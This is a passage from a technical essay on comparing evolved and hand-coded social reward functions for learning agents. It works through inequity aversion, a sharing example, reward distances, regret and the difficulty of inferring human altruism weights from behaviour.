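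Neither remedy deals with agents that can influence their own detectors. Byrnes points out that sympathy gives people a reason to look away from suffering, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy or is fine. Suppose an agent beside a suffering partner can help, look away or keep watching. A drive based on perceived suffering gives these actions rewards of 0, 0 and −1, and one based on actual suffering gives 0, −1 and −1. If the next situation doesn't depend on the action, the VAL forms are (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The products of their matching entries sum to 1/3 and the squares of each form's entries sum to 2/3, so the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. If the comparison leaves out looking away, the distance is 0. The transitions must therefore include the ways an agent could avoid noticing suffering.

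### A sharing example

In a simple constructed example, an agent and its partner hold (3, 0), (2, 0) or (1, 1) units, with the agent's holding listed first. The three cases are equally likely at each step, regardless of what happened before. The agent can keep everything or give one unit to its partner.

The coded drive is inequity aversion with α = 1 and β = 0.6, applied to the holdings after the action. The evolved social term is 0.6 times the partner's holding, a simple version of what Wang and colleagues found in Cleanup.

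| Holdings | Coded drive if the agent keeps | Coded drive if it gives | Coded gain from giving | Evolved gain from giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | −0.6 × 3 = −1.8 | −0.6 × 1 = −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| (2, 0) | −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −1 × 2 = −2 | −2 | 0.6 |

We can again calculate the distance from the gains. Their products sum to 0.72 + 0.72 − 1.2 = 0.24. Their squares sum to 1.44 + 1.44 + 4 = 6.88 for the coded drive and 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 for the evolved term. The correlation is 0.24/√(6.88 × 1.08) ≈ 0.088, and the distance is √(0.912/2) ≈ 0.675.

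Giving reduces the agent's own holding by one unit, so adding that holding to both rewards lowers every gain by 1. The gains become (0.2, 0.2, −3) and (−0.4, −0.4, −0.4). Their products sum to 1.04 and their squares to 9.08 and 0.48, so the correlation is 0.498. If the (1, 1) case never occurs, only the first two gains count, and they are proportional in both comparisons.

| Comparison | Correlation | Distance |
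|---|---|---|
| Social parts, all three cases | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| Totals, all three cases | 0.498 | 0.501 |
| Social parts, without (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Totals, without (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

The two rewards are related, even though their distance of 0.675 looks like that between unrelated rewards. Both favour giving when the agent has more, but they disagree strongly when the holdings are equal, and the correlation lets the agreement and disagreement offset each other. The distance also depends on how often the holdings are equal. It would be 0.40 if they were equal on 10 per cent of steps and 0.84 if they were equal on 60 per cent. Listing the gains case by case is more informative than giving the single number.

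It is doubtful that the complete rewards are more alike in the conduct they favour than their social parts are, although the 0.501 suggests greater similarity. The same action is best under both rewards in two of the three cases when only the social parts are counted, but only in the (1, 1) case when the totals are used. In the other two cases, the coded drive still favours giving, which the evolved reward never does.

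Regret doesn't settle the matter either. Under the coded social part, the best and worst policies differ by 1.2 + 1.2 + 2 = 4.4 over the three cases, and an agent that follows the evolved term loses 2 of this, or 45 per cent. Under the evolved term, an agent that follows the coded social part loses 0.6 out of 1.8, or 33 per cent. For the totals, the losses are 0.4 out of 3.4 (12 per cent) and 0.8 out of 1.2 (67 per cent). The average loss over the two directions is 39 per cent for both the social terms and the totals.

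The distance fell because we added the same term to both rewards. If each unit were worth 10 to the agent, the gains would be (−8.8, −8.8, −12) and (−9.4, −9.4, −9.4), and the distance would be 0.08. Neither agent would ever give anything away, and a researcher who looked only at the total rewards might mistakenly conclude that evolution had rediscovered inequity aversion.

Without the (1, 1) case, the agent always starts at least two units ahead, so giving one unit narrows the gap by two and gives the partner one more. Guilt about being ahead and pleasure at the partner's gain therefore rank all policies identically, so the distance of 0 doesn't show that the two motives are the same. The agent is also never behind, so this comparison doesn't test α, the envy half of the coded drive.

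**The 1** comes from a difference in scale that the distance between the social parts ignores. When the agent is ahead, the coded drive gives it a total of own − 0.6 × (own − partner) = 0.4 × own + 0.6 × partner, while the evolved reward gives it own + 0.6 × partner. The coded drive therefore values a unit more in the partner's hands, so that agent always gives, while the evolved reward values it more in the agent's own hands, so that agent never gives.

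This scale can largely determine the distance between the totals. If evolution raised the weight on the partner's holding from 0.6 to 1.2, the distance between the social parts, with all three cases included, would stay at 0.675. But the evolved total would gain 0.2 from giving in every case, the correlation would change from 0.498 to −0.498, and the distance between the totals would rise from 0.501 to 0.865. The distance would rise even though the two agents would act alike in two of the three cases instead of one, because the disagreement would move to the (1, 1) case, where the choice makes the largest difference under the coded drive.

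A useful report should give the distance between the social parts, the distance between the totals, the size of each social part relative to a unit of the agent's own payoff, and the shares of transitions in which the agent is ahead, level and behind. It should also include the usual controls and the distances to rival theories. Here, if we compared the evolved term only with inequity aversion, we would learn only that this theory fails. Including plain benevolence shows that it explains the term much better, at distance 0.

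### From the model to people

Suppose an evolved reward came out only 0.10 from a coded drive. It would be tempting to say that evolution in a simulation had produced something close to a human motive. The triangle inequality shows what else we would need. If E is the evolved reward, M the coded model and H the human drive, then

|d(E, M) − d(M, H)| ≤ d(E, H) ≤ d(E, M) + d(M, H).

All three distances must use the same metric, the same transitions and the same partners.

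The score would be meaningful if the model were very close to the human drive, as with the stand-in in the first section. But if the model is 0.60 from the human drive, the evolved reward is between 0.50 and 0.70 from it, and its correlation with the human drive is between 0.50 and 0.02. Without knowing d(M, H), we can't use the score of 0.10 to judge how close the evolved reward is to the human drive.

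A bad score is just as uninformative. Suppose an evolved reward is 0.675 from a model that is 0.60 from the human drive. The evolved reward could be as little as 0.075 from the human drive, which would make it a better account of people than the model we judged it against.

For inequity aversion, d(M, H) is unknown, but it is probably not small for everyone. Hughes and colleagues note that the model has explained behaviour in many laboratory games, including ones where people divide money or contribute to a common fund. They also say that many people, but not all, are averse to inequity, and that the evidence is mixed for Fehr and Schmidt's claim that people mind being behind more than being ahead. H may vary across people, in which case we would need to measure the distance from an evolved reward to each person's drive or to each common type. Byrnes's proposal is further from being testable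 because the drive isn't yet a formula, so nobody can compute d(M, H) for it.

Estimating H means inferring a reward from what people do. Villin and Dimitrakakis model an agent's reward as its own intrinsic reward plus an altruism weight times the average intrinsic reward of its partners. They prove that even if we know everyone's altruism weight, watching one group determines each intrinsic reward only up to shaping averaged over the partners' current behaviour. This shaping is harmless only with those partners. If we see every agent in two sufficiently different groups, we can recover the altruism weights exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant.

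The difference was large in their simulations. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, their best method had an altruism error of 0.024 when the recorded runs came from four different groups and 0.352 when they all came from one. The simulations had three players, 512 states and 200 runs of 1,000 steps each, for a total of 200,000 decisions, which is more than most experiments on people record.

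The method also assumes that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everybody. If Byrnes is right that the same person feels sympathy for friends and schadenfreude towards enemies, the second assumption fails, and moving people between groups changes the weight we are trying to measure. An experiment with strangers could reduce this problem, but it would measure only a drive towards strangers.

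In the sharing example, guilt and benevolence fit the data equally well if everyone starts well ahead of their partner, however many people take part. To measure how far a coded drive is from a human one, we also have to observe people when they are level with their partner and when they are behind.
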